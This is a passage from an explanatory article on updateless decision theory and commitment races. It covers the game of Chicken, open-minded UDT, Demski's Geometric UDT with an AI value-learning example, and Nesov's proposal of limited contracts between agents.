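Alice cannot achieve the result in the last row with a policy that depends only on Bob's move. If she always dares, only a committed Bob will dare, so when she sees him dare, she knows she is about to crash. But if her policy were to swerve whenever she saw him dare, a Bob who responds to her policy would dare too. She could reach −0.05 only if committed Bobs had some visible feature that the others could not fake.

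Soto's claim is therefore correct about agents in general, since always making the best response to what one has seen is incompatible with always doing what was best beforehand. The definitions don't determine how much an agent has to give up. Alice falls 0.45 short in this game, while the agent with the bet and the mugging gives up nothing. Soto mentions unpublished work by a researcher known as Diffractor in which updateless policies eventually get good payoffs, assuming that not too much information is harmful to learn.

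Yudkowsky objected to describing an updateless agent as afraid of information. He thinks such an agent can learn anything, because learning is just responding to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. The only exception is when an opponent punishes the agent for having learned something, and he expects such an opponent to end up worse off for doing so. For example, the Alice who always dares knows that Bob is committed and dares anyway, so Bob can't use her knowledge to make her back down.

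Soto agreed, and said that his talk of fear had been a caricature. He meant the trade-off between letting an action depend on some information and not letting it. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't settle how Alice should make that choice. She should ignore Bob's move if her prior is 5 per cent and respond to it if her prior is 20 per cent. Two updateless agents with different priors can each respond exactly as their past selves wished and still crash.

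Yudkowsky expects very intelligent agents to find a way to coordinate. Soto doubts that intelligence alone will be enough, because the problem may get harder as the agents get smarter. A Go player who improves will beat humans more easily but will still find it just as hard to beat a copy of themselves. More capable agents can find better ways to coordinate, and also better ways to trick each other out of a slightly larger share.

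He is also unsure whether updateless agents would do well over time. With a 5 per cent chance of meeting a committed opponent, always daring has the better expected payoff in each game. But if a crash destroys the player, an agent that always dares has about a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving a hundred games. Agents that update might last longer, although bullies could take most of what they have.

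### Making bullies pay

One reader of Soto's argument proposed that Alice should first offer Bob a fair arrangement, such as a shared coin toss to decide who swerves. Each would then lose 0.5 on average. If she finds that he has committed himself to daring, she should dare just often enough that he loses more than he would have with the toss. With these payoffs, that means daring more than 5 per cent of the time. If she dares 6 per cent of the time, a committed Bob loses 0.6 on average. Alice loses 1.54 on average, compared with 1 if she always swerved.

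Soto asked why Alice should accept the extra loss once she knows that Bob is committed, unless she values fairness for its own sake. Bob may also have a different idea of what is fair, and may punish anyone who differs too much from it. The proposal works if Bob foresees Alice's policy and shares her view of a fair toss, but she has to guess in advance whether he does.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post on how an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would handle the problem, originally argued, more optimistically, that an agent can easily resist another's influence by not simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The author still thought that the proposed solution might keep an overlap between two agents' commitments from turning into a disaster, but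 only if the overlap was small to begin with.

### Updating on calculations only

Another compromise is to be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Its supporters like that it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking. A race to commit would also end sensibly, because an agent would swerve once it worked out that Bob was bound to dare.

Swerving in that case also has a disadvantage. The proof-searching computer loses to the human because it updates on its calculations. An agent of this kind avoids losing 10, but it loses 1 whenever it meets an opponent who can foresee that it will give way.

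Soto has two further objections. The first is that philosophers, following W. V. Quine, have long doubted that a sharp line separates truths known by reasoning alone from truths known by observation. The supporter of the compromise answers that the line is clear enough for a given agent, because some information arrives through its sensors and the rest comes from its own computations. This answer seems adequate for building one agent, and Soto is willing to assume that all the agents that matter would draw the line in the same place.

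He worried more about his other objection, that even if everyone agreed where the line was, some agents might gain by ignoring it and committing before they calculated. An agent can safely update on its calculations only if it is confident that others will not exploit this. Soto thought most deliberation was probably safe in practice, but did not expect all agents to settle on the same rule. Demski, who in 2019 still favoured being updateless about observations but saw no sense in it for calculations, was instead uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

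### Choosing which facts to ignore

The line between observations and calculations is one of many an agent could draw. Soto describes the alternatives by listing the pieces of information the agent might learn and asking which ones its actions will depend on. Each commitment corresponds to a set of pieces that the agent will ignore. With three pieces, *p*, *q* and *r*, there are eight such sets, from the empty set, where the agent ignores nothing, to the full set, where it ignores everything.

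Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice. An agent that ignores only *p* updates more than one that ignores both *p* and *q*. But an agent that ignores only *p* cannot be ranked against one that ignores only *q*, since each uses something the other ignores, so there is no single scale from updating to updateless.

Ignoring a fact in this sense means that no action depends on it, so an agent that ignored everything would do the same thing whatever happened. This is stricter than updatelessness as Yudkowsky understands it, because his agent may choose a policy that uses some facts in some situations, and so may end up anywhere in the lattice.

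A real agent cannot list everything it might learn, so Soto has it commit to a program that decides whether to use each new piece of information. A very simple program might reject any statement that contains the word "dare". It would be easy to predict but often wrong. A more sophisticated program might run a copy of the agent's whole reasoning on each statement, but its decisions would be hard to predict, and the copy might react badly to what it read. Soto concludes that refining the formalism would not help much in choosing a commitment.

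### Revising the prior

Macé and colleagues address the case in which a commitment turns out to rest on an oversight. Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that Bob might be committed. She expects him to swerve, and plans always to dare. Then she sees him dare, which she had thought impossible, and realises that such opponents exist. A "closed-minded" agent would stick to its plan. An "open-minded" agent asks what prior it ought to have had at the start, given the possibilities it now recognises, and follows the policy that was best by that prior. If Alice decides that she should have given the two kinds of Bob equal odds, the options look like this:

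| | Bob is committed | Bob responds | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan and dare | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Revise the prior and swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

She swerves. But a Bob who responds can foresee this too, and he will dare to make her think of committed opponents. Her open-mindedness then lowers her payoff by 1 in a game she would otherwise have won. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality, since an agent that refuses to revise its plan will crash into opponents it now believes are common. They also note that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded because others may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, and so be more influenced by it.

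One of the three explained in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that they meant to allow an agent to revise its prior after philosophical reflection on how to set priors, as well as after becoming aware of new possibilities.

An agent's possible selves might also bargain over its policy, as the discussion of repeated muggings suggested. Demski gives an example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, using Nesov's stakes of $100 and $10,000. The agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times based on a single coin toss. An agent that maximises its expected money pays all five times. Demski instead maximises the product of the final wealth in the two branches, which is a standard way to model a fair bargain. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times leaves $200 and $30,500, for a product of 6,100,000, so the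 agent pays only twice.

Demski turned this into a definite proposal in November 2025, in *Geometric UDT*, where the parties to the bargain are the agent's hypotheses. The agent guarantees each hypothesis at least what it would get if the agent simply updated, then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains above that level. In his example, an AI's makers think human values are equally likely to favour rainbows or puppies, and the AI will be able to find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. He adds that each set of values gives just as much weight to what the AI would have done in the world where the other set is correct.

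| Policy | Value if rainbows are right | Value if puppies are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Find out, then make what people value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An ordinary updateless agent always makes rainbows, even after discovering that people value puppies. Demski's proposal rules this out because it guarantees the puppy hypothesis 90. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the AI does no better than by finding out which one is true and acting on the answer. The average therefore falls from 100 to 95.

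One commenter thought that always making rainbows was correct, since under both sets of values it doesn't matter which world is real, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would follow if the even odds represented what people want. If the odds instead represent people's uncertainty about what they want, he thinks it is better to protect whichever values turn out to be theirs.

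The proposal also has technical faults. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, anything that helps one hurts the other, so they can never both gain. The product is then zero at best, and the method does not favor improvements that would benefit all the other hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule needs an explicit ban on policies that leave hypotheses worse off than the guarantee. LessWrong's page on open-minded updatelessness, last edited in May 2026, lists no later post on the subject.

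Even with these faults repaired, the bargain would take place inside a single agent. It would stop Alice from ignoring one of her hypotheses about Bob, but Bob would bargain among different hypotheses, and the proposal does not ensure that the two results are compatible.

### Contracts of limited scope

Nesov suggests that an agent should consider which limited contracts it would reach with other agents and with other possible versions of itself, rather than look for one policy to cover everything. Each contract binds only those that accept it, and the agent acts on whichever contracts apply to its situation.

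In his example, agent O knows that the 100th digit of π is odd, E is a hypothetical version of O that believes it is even, and U is a version that has not calculated it. O has a reason to take account of E as U understands it, even if O thinks no sane version of itself could believe the digit is even. E matters to U because U cannot yet rule out an even digit, and U matters to O because O was in U's position before calculating. If Omega asked for money because the digit was odd, O would carry out the contract to pay that U would have accepted.

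This explains how an agent could care about a mathematically impossible version of itself without pretending not to know the digit, but it does not force O to accept the contract. Someone who sees no reason to pay for the benefit of a world where the coin landed differently can also deny that U, an earlier state of ignorance, has any claim on O. Nesov also gives no procedure for deciding which hypothetical agents are entitled to a contract, or on what terms.

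In Chicken, Alice and Bob could contract to toss a coin and have the loser swerve. Both would have to think of this contract, and expect the other to accept it, before either committed to daring. Each would need to spend time thinking about the other, and an agent that fears the other will commit first has a reason not to spend that time.
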